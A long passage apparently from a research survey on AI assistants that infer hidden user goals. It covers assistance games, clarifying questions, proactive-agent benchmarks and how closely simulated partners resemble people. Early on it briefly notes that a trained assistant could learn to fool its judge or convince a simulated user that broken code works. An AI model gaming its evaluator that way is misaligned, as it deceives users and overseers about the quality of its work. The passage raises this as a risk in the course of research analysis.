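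- **Partner.** A language model reads the description and plays the person, perhaps after fine-tuning on real conversations.
- **Reward.** At the end of the conversation, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task.

The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because a question takes only one message and a wrong guess may ruin the whole conversation. It would also gain less from deception, because even if it convinced the simulated person that broken code works, the judge would still compare the result with the description or run the hidden tests. An assistant could still learn to fool the judge, so the protection depends on the quality of the judge or the tests.

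AssistanceZero itself would be hard to transfer to conversation, because its goal head fills in a grid and its search picks from a fixed set of moves. A conversation has no grid of possible wishes or fixed set of replies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, and proposes another way to plan.

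REVOIR asks a language model to suggest several things the user might mean and to weigh each one against the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each meaning and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In the fork example, the decision to wait rested on the same reasoning.

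On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences without any training. An assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a finished answer, REVOIR often went ahead without asking. Ordinary reasoning models adapted badly and generally asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

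*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the training proposal, though without AssistanceZero's search or goal predictions. A simulated user and two judges know what the user wants, and the assistant has to find out over a conversation of up to five turns. The researchers varied only the simulated user. When it was a language model told to play a person, real people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user was fine-tuned on messages from real people, this rose to 58%. In this experiment, training made the assistant detectably better for real people only with such fine-tuning, which Laidlaw and colleagues had mentioned as an optional extra.

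*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) applies the same general idea to questions alone. Its training method rewards a language model according to how much value it recovers from details a simulated user left out. One version trains the model with a patient user who answers a fixed number of questions, and another with an impatient user who may stop at any time. The researchers expected the impatient user to teach the model to ask its most valuable question first.

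*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and Tuyls, 2025) uses only existing text to train a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment instead of inferring a goal. Simulated programmers solved an average of 192% more problems with it than with an SFT assistant, and 18 human participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. AssistanceZero also beat an imitation-trained assistant by a wide margin in Minecraft, but the coding result shows that this is possible without modelling what the user wants. Nobody seems to have tried an empowerment assistant in MBAG, where it would have to place particular blocks in a house whose design it has not been shown.

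## What instruction-following evaluations leave out

Most tests of language models begin with a request. An *instruction-following evaluation* states a task in words and scores whether the output follows those instructions. IFEval (2023), for example, gives a model a prompt with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. If the prompt asks for at least 400 words and the model writes 380, it fails that requirement, however good the text is. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) still uses IFEval as one of six standard benchmarks for comparing recent models, and groups it with the coding test SWE-bench and several others in which the user asks and the model answers.

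In an instruction-following evaluation, the prompt contains the goal, so the model may have to interpret the wording but doesn't have to work out what someone wants from what she is doing. The test begins when the request arrives, so the model never has to decide whether it is too early to help. Nobody else is working on the task, so the model can't duplicate a partner's work or get in her way.

A test with a hidden goal and an active partner can measure how an assistant copes when these things are not settled:

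- The assistant has to infer the goal from behaviour, and the evaluator can compare its estimate with the truth as the work goes on.
- It has to choose between acting and waiting. Fetching a fork too early can waste steps, and so can fetching it too late.
- Its work has to complement the partner's. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues found that an assistant trained to predict the builder's next move saved the builder very little work.
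- It has to recover from wrong guesses, for example by noticing that nobody needs the second fork and putting it back.

An assistant can do well at some of these and badly at others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash saved the partner time in Online Watch-And-Help but not in a simpler gridworld, where their guesses about the partner's goal kept changing.

### Learning the goal while acting on it

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues give a theoretical reason to test these abilities together. They compare a reward-learning agent, which first learns its goal from human feedback and then pursues it, with an assistive agent, which uses a single policy for both learning and acting. The assistive agent can therefore take into account how its actions now will affect what it can learn later.

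In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is out, and it doesn't know which filling she wants. Suppose there are three equally likely fillings, the dough takes 20 minutes, filling and baking take another 40, and she will be home in 20 minutes. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the few seconds it takes to ask her.)

| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance of the right filling |
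|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start now | 60 minutes | 1 in 3 |
| Wait for her, ask, then start | 80 minutes | Certain |
| Make the dough, ask when she comes home, then fill and bake | 60 minutes | Certain |

The third plan is the best. Dough is useful whichever filling she wants, so the robot can start on it at once and put off the part that depends on her answer. An agent that must finish learning before it acts can't follow this plan. A designer could let it switch between learning and acting, but to choose the right moment to switch, it would have to weigh the value of each, which is the same calculation an assistive agent already makes.

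The same argument implies two other behaviours. First, an assistive agent asks only questions whose answers affect what it will do, so if there are no cherries in the house, it has no reason to ask whether its partner likes cherry pie. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues for the point that an assistant learning as it acts can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions. Second, the agent learns from its partner's ordinary actions. If she comes in and starts peeling apples, it can skip asking which pie she wants.

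Shah and colleagues demonstrate these behaviours in small environments. The argument shows that a good policy would include them, but not that training will find such a policy. In Minecraft, for example, most assistants trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up doing almost nothing. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) offers some early evidence that training can work. In its tasks, both players earn a point for each object they collect of the right class and lose one for any other. One experiment further restricted what the agents could see, to test whether the assistant would look for information. The pair averaged 4.7 points, 1.9 of them from the assistant's own actions. The assistant could hardly have scored that far above zero without learning which objects counted.

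### When the partner also talks

Real partners usually say something, but what they say is often incomplete. Suppose someone takes two plates out of a cupboard and asks, "Can you get the glasses?" She hasn't said how many, so an assistant that uses only her words has to guess. One that also saw her take out the plates will probably bring two.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that uses inverse planning to infer a partner's goal from both her actions and her words. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan the partner might have in mind, then estimates how likely she would be to act and speak as she did if that were her plan. A language model supplies the likelihood of the words. CLIPS can help before settling on one goal, because it chooses the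 action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

The researchers tested CLIPS on a puzzle with doors, keys and gems and on household tasks in VirtualHome. They compared it with an assistant that followed instructions literally, with GPT-4V, and with versions of inverse planning that used only one of the two kinds of evidence. CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and helped more than these alternatives, and its judgements were close to those of human raters. The comparison with single-source inverse planning will stay relevant the longest. GPT-4V is now an old model, but an assistant that ignores one kind of evidence will have the same problem whatever model it uses.

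#### Choosing when to speak

In *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), the assistant can talk as well. Neither player can see everything, so each may know where something is that the other needs. At every step the assistant can share a fact, ask for one, or say nothing. Sharing a fact s has the value

R(share s) = KL(partner's plan if she knew s ‖ her current plan) − C

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the fact would change what the partner does next, and C is the penalty for talking. A question is valued the same way, but by how much the answer would change the assistant's own plan. Silence has a value of 0, so the assistant speaks only if some message's benefit exceeds its penalty.

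Suppose the plates are on the coffee table, C is 0.5, and the partner will go to the fridge with probability 0.8 and to the coffee table with probability 0.2. If the assistant tells her where the plates are, she will certainly go to the coffee table. The divergence is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, so speaking is worth 1.11. If she was already 90% likely to go to the coffee table, the divergence is only about 0.11, and the assistant should keep quiet. Telling her where the salmon is wouldn't change her plan at all and would be worth −0.5. (These numbers are invented too.)

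The formula measures how much a plan changes, not how much it improves. If two equally distant cupboards contain plates, telling the partner about the second one might change her route without saving her any time. Ying and colleagues use the change in plan as a substitute because the effect of a sentence on the whole task is hard to estimate directly.

They tested GOMA in two environments. One was a version of Overcooked in which the cooks work in separate rooms and cooked food gradually goes cold. The cooks therefore need to know about each other's progress. The total cost adds up steps, messages and a penalty for cold food:

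| Assistant in Overcooked | Total cost |
|---|---|
| GOMA | 58.1 |
| No messages | 65.1 |
| Reports every finished step and regularly asks for updates | 72.0 |

The assistant that talked by a fixed rule did worse on this measure than the silent one, and talking helped only when the assistant chose when to talk.

The other environment was VirtualHome, where the simulated partner named only some of the things she wanted and the assistant had to infer the rest. GOMA's speedup across 25 scenarios was 0.56. In one case, the assistant worked out from a request that the partner needed two plates and two forks. When it saw her open the fridge, it told her that the plates were on the coffee table. An assistant driven by a language model sent about three messages per task, all about its own part of the work. An assistant that mentioned objects at random sent more than five messages, and did slightly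 better than a silent one because it occasionally said something useful.

Twelve people then did five household trials each, one alone and one with each of four assistants, in random order. GOMA again produced the largest speedup and the lowest cost, and the participants rated it highest on all four questions. The assistant that mentioned random objects lost its small advantage because people stopped paying attention to it, which the simulated partner had not done. Participants thought only GOMA understood their goal, although the language-model assistant inferred goals by the same method. They evidently judged an assistant's understanding by whether its remarks helped them.

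This small trial ran three sessions in each of 20 scenarios, so no scenario was tried with all five set-ups. Some differences between assistants may therefore come from differences between scenarios. The result about irrelevant remarks seems more robust, since the participants' complaints explain it.

### Office work with unstated requirements

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether language-model agents can handle needs that a user hasn't stated. They usually begin with a request, so they fall between instruction-following evaluations and games like Online Watch-And-Help.

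*π-BENCH* (2026) has 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user works with the assistant through 20 sessions that share the same files. A session starts with a short request that leaves out some of what the user wants, such as a naming convention that she and the assistant settled on earlier. The benchmark contains 524 of these *hidden intents*, and each one ends in one of three ways:

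- The assistant satisfies it without hearing about it.
- The assistant asks a question that targets it, and the user answers.
- The assistant does neither, and the user has to bring it up.

The *proactivity* score is the share of hidden intents that end in either of the first two ways. *Completeness* is the share of items on a separate checklist that the finished work satisfies. The user eventually supplies whatever the assistant has missed, so an assistant can wait for every detail and still complete the task.

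| Model | Proactivity (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.6 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 |

Kimi K2.5 came last in proactivity by a wide margin but fifth in completeness. It could do the work once it had all the requirements, but its users had to spell out more of them, and its sessions took the most turns. Seed2.0 Pro tied for fourth in proactivity but produced the least complete work. A test that scored only the final files would rank Kimi well above Seed without counting the extra effort Kimi's users put in.

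The two scores differ even more between types of task. When the assistants prepared legal matters for handover, they averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They could usually draft the document, but the user had to point out missing materials and follow-up work. In drug design and formulation, they averaged 68.0% for completeness and 84.9% for proactivity, perhaps because the scientific constraints were easier to find in the files than to turn into a thorough report.

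The proactivity score depends partly on remembering the user. The researchers removed the earlier sessions that certain tasks depended on and retested three models. Proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average and completeness by only 2.5. Without the history, the assistants mostly did the same work, but only after the user repeated herself.

The proactivity score gives an assistant the same credit for asking a question as for getting something right unprompted. This makes sense when only the user can know the answer. But an assistant that asks about a file format it used last week scores as well as one that remembers it, although the user would notice the difference. GPT-5.4 also played the users and graded the open-ended work, so its narrow lead in proactivity is weak evidence that it is more proactive. Those extra roles are less likely to explain Kimi's deficit of about 24 points, especially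 since audits by experts and other models disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgements.

### Help that needs the user's permission

The *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), or PARE, gives the assistant no request. A simulated user moves between apps on a phone, one screen at a time, while the assistant watches her actions and incoming notifications. For example, it might see a half-finished shopping list and a message from a roommate that they are out of soap. It can then offer to add soap to the list. It does so if the user accepts and goes back to watching if she declines.

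The benchmark has 143 scenarios, and each model attempted every scenario four times:

| Model | Scenarios completed (%) | Completed in all four attempts (%) | Turns with a proposal (%) | Proposals accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 67.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 | 37.4 | 17.5 | 28.1 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 71.2 |
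| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 1.4 | 23.0 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0 | 0.7 | 14.2 | 17.6 |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash completed the same number of scenarios, but Claude interrupted the user about a third less often. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals as Claude but completed fewer scenarios. An evaluation that reported only completed tasks would not show these differences in interruptions and proposals.

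Qwen's acceptance rate was nearly as high as Gemini 3 Flash's, yet it completed less than half as many scenarios. Nathani and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble carrying out a task than working out what the user wants. That may be right, but acceptance is a share of the proposals a model made, while completion is a share of all the scenarios, including any in which the model never proposed the right thing. Qwen could therefore have failed some scenarios because it never made the right proposal.

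In three-quarters of cases, the user at first ignored Gemma's proposal and looked for more information herself. Often an assistant has read a whole email when the user has seen only the notification, so she can't yet tell whether its suggestion makes sense. The assistant would do better to wait until she has opened the email. The reason for waiting is different from the one in the fork example, because here the assistant may already know enough and it is the user who needs more information.

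### Needs that only come up in conversation

Harfi and colleagues use *ProactBench* to test whether a chatbot picks up on what a user has implied. Their 198 scripted dialogues contain 624 points at which a model's reply is scored against criteria written beforehand. Early in the conversation, the model has to draw a conclusion from one detail, and later it has to combine several. At the end, after the user has said the job is finished, it has to offer something useful based on what she mentioned earlier. In one dialogue, the user is about to load a car with equipment for an event. A good reply suggests packing the equipment in reverse order, so that whatever she needs first comes out first.

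Among 16 models, Qwen3.5-397B did best at the early points, passing 72.9%, and GPT-5.5 did best in the middle of the conversation, passing 75.4%. The closing points were much harder. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, Qwen3.5-397B 17.0% and Kimi-K2.6 7.4%, although Kimi was about as good as GPT-5.5 on several coding and mathematics tests. Models typically failed by giving a friendly but empty sign-off or repeating work they had already delivered.

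These results only partly support the idea that standard evaluations miss something. Scores at the early and middle points had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with scores on the six standard benchmarks, so the usual tests are already a fairly good guide to how well a model picks up hints during a conversation. The correlation for the closing points was 0.51, though with 16 models it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71.

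The size of GPT-5.5's lead at the closing points also depended on which model was the judge. On a scale that gives half credit for partial answers, GPT-5.5 was 25.5 points ahead of the next model with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but only 8.2 ahead with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6.

Harfi and colleagues argue that models could make useful closing suggestions but don't by default. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria for each reply, human raters preferred the resulting replies to its usual ones in 80% of 144 comparisons. This shows that people like good closing suggestions. It is weaker evidence about what the model can do unaided, because the model may have learned from the criteria which detail to pick up on.

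### Reading intentions from a screen

Unlike *ProactBench*, *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives models no dialogue to interpret. The researchers recorded 67.5 hours of 54 novices using programs such as Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The participants thought aloud, which gave the researchers evidence of what each novice was trying to do and when they were stuck, but the models saw only frames from the screen recordings.

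Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best of eight models at choosing which of four kinds of help a user needed (55.0%, where guessing would give 25%), but it detected only 8.9% of the clips in which the user needed help. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 78.1% of those clips and was right about whether the user needed help in 69.8% of all clips. Always answering "yes" would have scored 66%, which is close to Gemini's score and higher than those of the other seven models.

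Claude was bad at recognizing when someone wants help. An instruction-following evaluation wouldn't test this, because a request already makes it clear that help is wanted. It would test only the skill Claude was good at. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the gap between the two skills is the more interesting finding.

Telling the models the user's state (frustrated, for instance, or confidently carrying out actions) improved their judgements considerably. GPT-4o went from 49.7% correct to 87.8%. But once a model has been told that a user is frustrated, there is little left to infer, so this mostly shows that the difficulty is in reading the screen.

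*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can describe the intention behind a series of taps and swipes on a phone, and predict what the user will want next. Its data comes from logs of 90 people, who described what they were doing when they switched apps, and from many more examples that language models generated for training. Small models trained on this data beat much larger ones that weren't. The best small model scored 54.2% at predicting the type of the next intention, compared with 34.5% for GPT-4o.

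The trained models were also almost perfect at telling where one intention ended and another began. This may have been easy to learn, since the participants' descriptions came when they switched apps. GPT-4o and the other commercial models in the comparison are old, and Yan and colleagues do not address when to interrupt the user. Their results are therefore better evidence that phone actions reveal intentions than that current models can use this information to help at the right moment.

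### When asking is cheaper than watching

An obvious objection is that the assistant could ask its partner how many forks to bring, so a test that forbids questions makes the problem artificially hard.

The strength of this objection depends on how many steps a question takes and what the assistant would learn by waiting. In the fork example, the partner was equally likely to be eating alone or with one other person, and an assistant that knew which would save 3 steps on average. Suppose that asking takes c steps, including the interruption, and always gets a correct answer. The table compares asking with watching the partner's next move. When she is eating alone, she goes back for a second plate 5% of the time in the middle column and 70% of the time in the last column.

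| What the assistant does | Her next move is informative | Her next move tells it little |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the fork at once | −1 | −1 |
| Watches one move, then decides | 2.2 | 0 |
| Asks, then decides | 3 − c | 3 − c |

If her next move is informative, the assistant should ask only if a question takes less than 0.8 steps. If it isn't, the assistant should ask even if a question takes up to 3 steps, because watching would leave it unsure and it would do nothing. If waiting for an informative move used up half of the 6 steps that the fork would save, watching would be worth only 1.0, and the assistant should ask if a question took less than 2 steps.

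One answer may also settle many decisions. "How many people are eating?" takes a second to ask, and the answer determines the number of plates, forks and glasses. The objection is therefore a good one for much of Online Watch-And-Help, because the assistant would learn most of what it otherwise has to infer through a short exchange at the start.

The objection is weaker when the goal is hard to put into words. A Minecraft player would need a long description to specify every block of a house, and could build a fair part of the house in the time it takes to write one. Nathani and colleagues point out that explaining a task takes effort, and that people sometimes don't know something needs doing, so they can't ask for it.

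Sometimes people don't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs she is still discovering. Most methods for learning preferences assume that people choose more or less optimally given what they want. But someone who is still exploring will often choose something she turns out to dislike, and a robot that assumes she chose it because she likes it will misjudge her preferences. Asking her wouldn't help much, since she could only report her current guess.

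Even when asking is the right approach, the assistant needs some idea of what the person might want in order to ask a good question. In GOMA's Overcooked kitchens, regular updates and questions given without such an idea were worse than silence. The objection is therefore a good reason to let assistants talk in these tests, but they would still need to infer what the person wants.

### What hidden-goal tests miss

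Correct help isn't always welcome. In the Minecraft game, a correct block earns a point even if the player was looking forward to placing it, and the score doesn't record whether she agreed to the help. The recordings in *GUIDE* come from open-ended work, where it matters a lot whether help is welcome. Yang, Yu and colleagues give the example of someone who moves an element around several times and then puts it back. She is finding out what she likes, but a program built for speed would treat those moves as waste.

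Researchers have tried several ways to leave people in control. Du and colleagues intend empowerment to preserve a person's autonomy. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* gives advice instead of making decisions for people. PARE comes closest to testing consent directly, because it requires the assistant to get permission before every task. However, its simulated user is told to be strict and reject vague proposals. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that real people vary in how much they trust an assistant, and that some would accept a proposal without checking it. PARE's apps also don't include banking, where accepting a proposal carelessly could be expensive. Harfi and colleagues note that attitudes to unsolicited advice vary between cultures, but all their simulated users are American.

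Hidden-goal tests also provide little evidence of whether an assistant does exactly as it is told. Neither Online Watch-And-Help nor the Minecraft game includes any instructions, so an assistant could score perfectly and still ignore a request to leave the top shelf alone. The assistance game framework doesn't rule this out, because an instruction is one more piece of evidence about θ, which an assistant with a poor model of how people talk might underweight.

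For example, after the partner goes back for a second plate, the assistant is 94% sure that the table is for two. If she then says "Leave the forks to me", it should stop bringing forks, whatever it believes about the number of guests. A score based only on steps would still reward it for bringing the fork. IFEval's simple checks are better suited to catching this kind of failure, because they test whether the model met the stated requirement and give no credit for a good guess about what the user wanted.

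## How far simulated partners behave like people

As the fork example showed, an assistant can do well with a simulated partner and still misread a person. For instance, if the simulated partner is a planner that keeps moving until the job is done, the assistant can learn that a partner who stands still has finished. A person who stands still might just be thinking or reading a text message.

How often such mistakes happen depends on how closely the simulated partner resembles people. To check the resemblance in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated partners with recordings of people.

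### Eight simulated builders

The recordings are the same 18 episodes, from five people, that supplied the SFT data. In nine of them people built with the expert helper, and in the other nine they built alone, with instructions to work quickly and efficiently. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one behaviour clone on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on all 18. They then added search to each clone to make a piKL model. The remaining two partners learned from the game's reward without human data, one through PPO and the other through AlphaZero.

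The comparison used two measures. *Cross entropy* measures how well a model predicts a person's next action. For each recorded action, one takes the probability that the model gave it, then averages the negative logarithms:

H = −(1/n) Σₜ log πᴴ(aₜ | hₜ, θ)

Lower is better, and 0 would mean that the model was certain of every action and always right. The clones and piKL models had to predict recordings that they had not trained on. (A piKL model gives no probability to moves its search never tries, so a single such move by a person would make H infinite. The researchers avoided this with a smoothed version that gives every action some probability.)

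The other measure is pace, the share of a house that the partner has built alone after a given number of minutes. Each model built 1,000 houses for this test. Both measures are necessary, because a model can predict single actions well and still build far too slowly.

| Simulated partner | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with a helper | Built after 3 min (%) | After 10 min (%) | After 20 min (%) |
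|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Clone, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8 | 30 | 58 |
| Clone, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10 | 40 | 71 |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9 | 41 | 71 |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25 | 66 | 82 |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26 | 74 | 92 |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26 | 75 | 91 |
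| People | – | – | 25 | 80 | 95 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the best clone typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 15%. The corresponding figures are 14% for the best piKL model, about 0.1% for AlphaZero, and about 1 in 200,000 for PPO. Giving equal probability to each of the game's roughly 20,000 actions would give a cross entropy of about 10, so PPO predicted people's moves worse than random guessing would.

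### Partners that maximize reward

Planners and reward-trained agents are faster and more consistent than people. After three minutes, the PPO and AlphaZero partners had built about three times as much as people had.

Reward-trained partners also build in a different order from people. If 50 missing blocks are within reach, each earns a point, and the total is much the same whichever comes first. The partner can settle on any efficient order, and nothing in its training favours the one a person would choose. A person will usually carry on with the row she has started. Training also gives the partner no reason to hesitate or stand back to look at the house, so it gives those actions almost no probability.

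A common remedy is to make the partner *noisily rational* (a *Boltzmann* model), so that it usually picks good actions and occasionally bad ones. The PPO partner approximated this. More noise makes a partner slower and more prone to error, which could bring it to a person's pace but wouldn't make it prefer to finish a row.

A Boltzmann partner's mistakes also differ in kind from a person's. It makes each mistake independently, whereas a person who miscounts the height of a wall may add a whole row. Suppose a simulated partner misplaces 5% of its blocks. The chance that it misplaces all five blocks of a particular row is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, so an assistant that trained with it will be practically certain that such a row belongs there. If people miscount one wall in 20, mistaken rows will be common, and the assistant would help to extend them.

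Carroll and colleagues found a similar pattern in Overcooked. Agents that had trained only with other programs predicted real players' actions poorly, while the cloned models predicted them reasonably well.

### Partners copied from recordings

The clones predicted people best but built much too slowly. After 10 minutes, the best clone had finished 41% of the house, about half as much as people had.

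Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. A clone that makes an odd move in 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. The odd move can put it in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. Cross entropy doesn't capture this because it is measured only in situations people reached.

In Overcooked, cloned cooks sometimes walked into each other repeatedly. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three steps stuck in the same place. With this rule, most pairs of clones scored about as well as an average human pair in three of the kitchens, but significantly lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

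Carroll and colleagues trained their clones on recordings of people playing, but removed games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. The clones therefore never learned from the players who had the most trouble. This is sensible if the aim is a competent partner, but those players might need an assistant most.

People building a house also seem to act partly on what happened earlier, not only on the blueprint and the present state of the house. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the best Minecraft clone's memory, its cross entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. Assistance games usually assume that the partner's policy depends only on s and θ, which leaves out this effect of history. Memory may also improve the clone's predictions by capturing what sort of player it is imitating, since a few moves can be enough to distinguish a beginner from an expert.

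### Clones that plan ahead

In piKL, a constant c sets the balance between earning reward and staying close to the clone. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values with the model based on all 18 episodes:

| Value of c | Cross entropy, person alone | Built after 3 min (%) | After 10 min (%) | After 20 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (more weight on reward) | 2.28 | 39 | 82 | 92 |
| 30 | 1.98 | 26 | 75 | 91 |
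| 50 (more weight on the clone) | 1.91 | 21 | 65 | 88 |
| People | – | 25 | 80 | 95 |

The researchers chose 30 because it predicted people fairly well and built at a pace similar to theirs. The close match in pace therefore partly results from how they chose the model and isn't independent evidence that piKL behaves like a person.

The chosen model is also less accurate when people have a helper, which is the situation it was meant for. Its cross entropy was 1.98 for people building alone and 2.20 for people with a helper, while that of the clone it was based on rose only from 1.89 to 1.99. This is probably because piKL plans its moves as if the other player will do nothing. A person who sees her helper start on the roof can leave it to the helper and build a wall, but piKL's plans take into account only the blocks already placed, not those the helper will add.

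### What the cross-play test added

Cross entropy and pace measure how closely a model resembles a person, but not whether it is a good training partner. To test that, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models and paired every assistant with every model for 100 episodes.

The assistants trained with piKL models did best, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how many actions they saved the partner. Those trained with PPO or AlphaZero partners did worst. The prediction test had slightly favoured the clones over piKL, so cross-play, unlike the prediction test, gave the researchers a reason to choose piKL. Assistants trained with clones may have done worse than those trained with piKL because a clone rarely gets near the end of a house, so the assistant sees little of the later stages.

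Cross-play can expose an assistant that relies on one partner's quirks. But six of the eight partners were derived from the same 18 recorded episodes, so an assistant trained with piKL was mostly paired with partners closely related to the one it trained with. The two partners not based on the recordings imitated people worst. None of the pairings shows how an assistant would cope with the habits of someone other than the five people recorded.

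The human figures are uncertain too. People's paces presumably come from the nine solo episodes, and if so, the difference between 75% for piKL and 80% for people could easily be chance. The evidence for the large differences is much better, since nine episodes are enough to show that people don't build 80% of a house in three minutes.

### When the assistant and its partner share a planner

In Online Watch-And-Help, the planner that controls the partner also serves as the assistant's model of her. The same planner generated the episodes from which NOPA's network learned to propose goals. NOPA therefore starts with an almost exact model of its partner's policy (πᴴ), and no assistant would have one that accurate for a person.

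This could make goal inference look more accurate than it would be with people, especially early in the task. It could also exaggerate the benefit of checking proposed goals against the partner's actions, which Puig and colleagues found to be important. NOPA's choice of what to fetch could also benefit, because it depends on an estimate of how long the partner would take to fetch the same thing. The oracle doesn't have to infer the goal, so its score should be less affected.

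NOPA drops a proposed goal after any action outside the predicted plan, so the size of the effect depends on how often people depart from the planner's predictions. As an example with invented percentages, suppose the plan for the true goal covers the partner's next action 98% of the time when the planner controls her, but 85% of the time when a person does, because a person might do something outside the plan, such as opening a window. The chance that the correct goal survives 10 steps is then 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 with the planner and 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20 with the person. NOPA can propose the goal again, but with a person it would keep dropping correct guesses.

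A direct test would run NOPA with and without the check against the partner's actions, using four kinds of partner: the original planner, a planner with different habits, a model trained to imitate real players, and people. If the check helped much less with the new partners, its original benefit came largely from the shared planner. Puig and colleagues ran a small trial with people and found no significant change in NOPA's speedup, but they didn't test the version without the check.

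MindZero provides some evidence that an assistant can infer goals in O-WAH without the shared planner. Its assistant learned from a language model's judgements instead and still saved the partner time.

The other benchmarks have weaker versions of the same problem. AssistanceZero's main comparison with other assistants paired it with the same partner it had trained with. Carroll and colleagues used separate clones for training and testing, but they expected the two to be more like each other than like a real person.

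### What most simulated partners never do

A simulated partner could match the recordings almost perfectly and still lack behaviour that matters for assistance, because the recordings contain little of it. Most of the partners in these benchmarks never do the following:

- **Change their goal.** A guest cancels, and the woman laying the table puts the second plate back. NOPA's mathematical model allows the goal to change, but each O-WAH episode has a single goal from start to finish.
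- **Act on a false belief.** Someone who has forgotten that the plates are in the dishwasher walks to an empty cupboard. An assistant that assumes she knows where everything is will conclude that she wants something else. In O-WAH and the Minecraft game, the partner can see everything that matters to the task. The partner in the original Watch-And-Help has to search, but it reasons correctly about what it has seen.
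- **Adapt to the assistant or teach it.** A person may choose a move for what it tells the assistant, as in the paperclip example.
- **Refuse help.** In O-WAH and the Minecraft game, the partner can undo unwanted work but can't tell the assistant to stop.
- **Differ in ability.** Most partners can do every part of the task, so the assistant only has to work out what they want.

Researchers have since added some of this behaviour, much as hidden-utility self-play added private tastes to Overcooked.

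### Partners who can't do everything

*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the partner six abilities, each a number between 0 and 1: how high she can reach, how much weight she can lift, and how well she can open, close, switch on and switch off household objects. The helper sees the room and the partner's actions, and has to infer what she is trying to do and what she can't manage. In one example, she puts a potato near the microwave but can't open the door. The ideal helper opens it and leaves the rest to her.

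The reward discourages unnecessary help. The helper earns 20 points for achieving one of the partner's goals, but loses 30 if she could have achieved it alone. Necessary help is therefore worth 20 and unnecessary help −10. If the helper thinks there is a probability p that she can't manage, helping has an expected value of

20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10

which is positive when p is above one third (ignoring a small cost for each step). A helper with this reward has to estimate ability as well as intention.

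Cao and colleagues tested helpers in 10 kitchens that they had not used in training. *Helping necessity* is meant to measure how much of the help the partner needed:

| Helper | Tasks completed (%) | Helping necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| Penalty for unnecessary help from the start | 18.1 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5 | 0.38 |
| No penalty | 48.8 | 0.46 |
| Penalty only after basic training | 48.3 | 0.50 |
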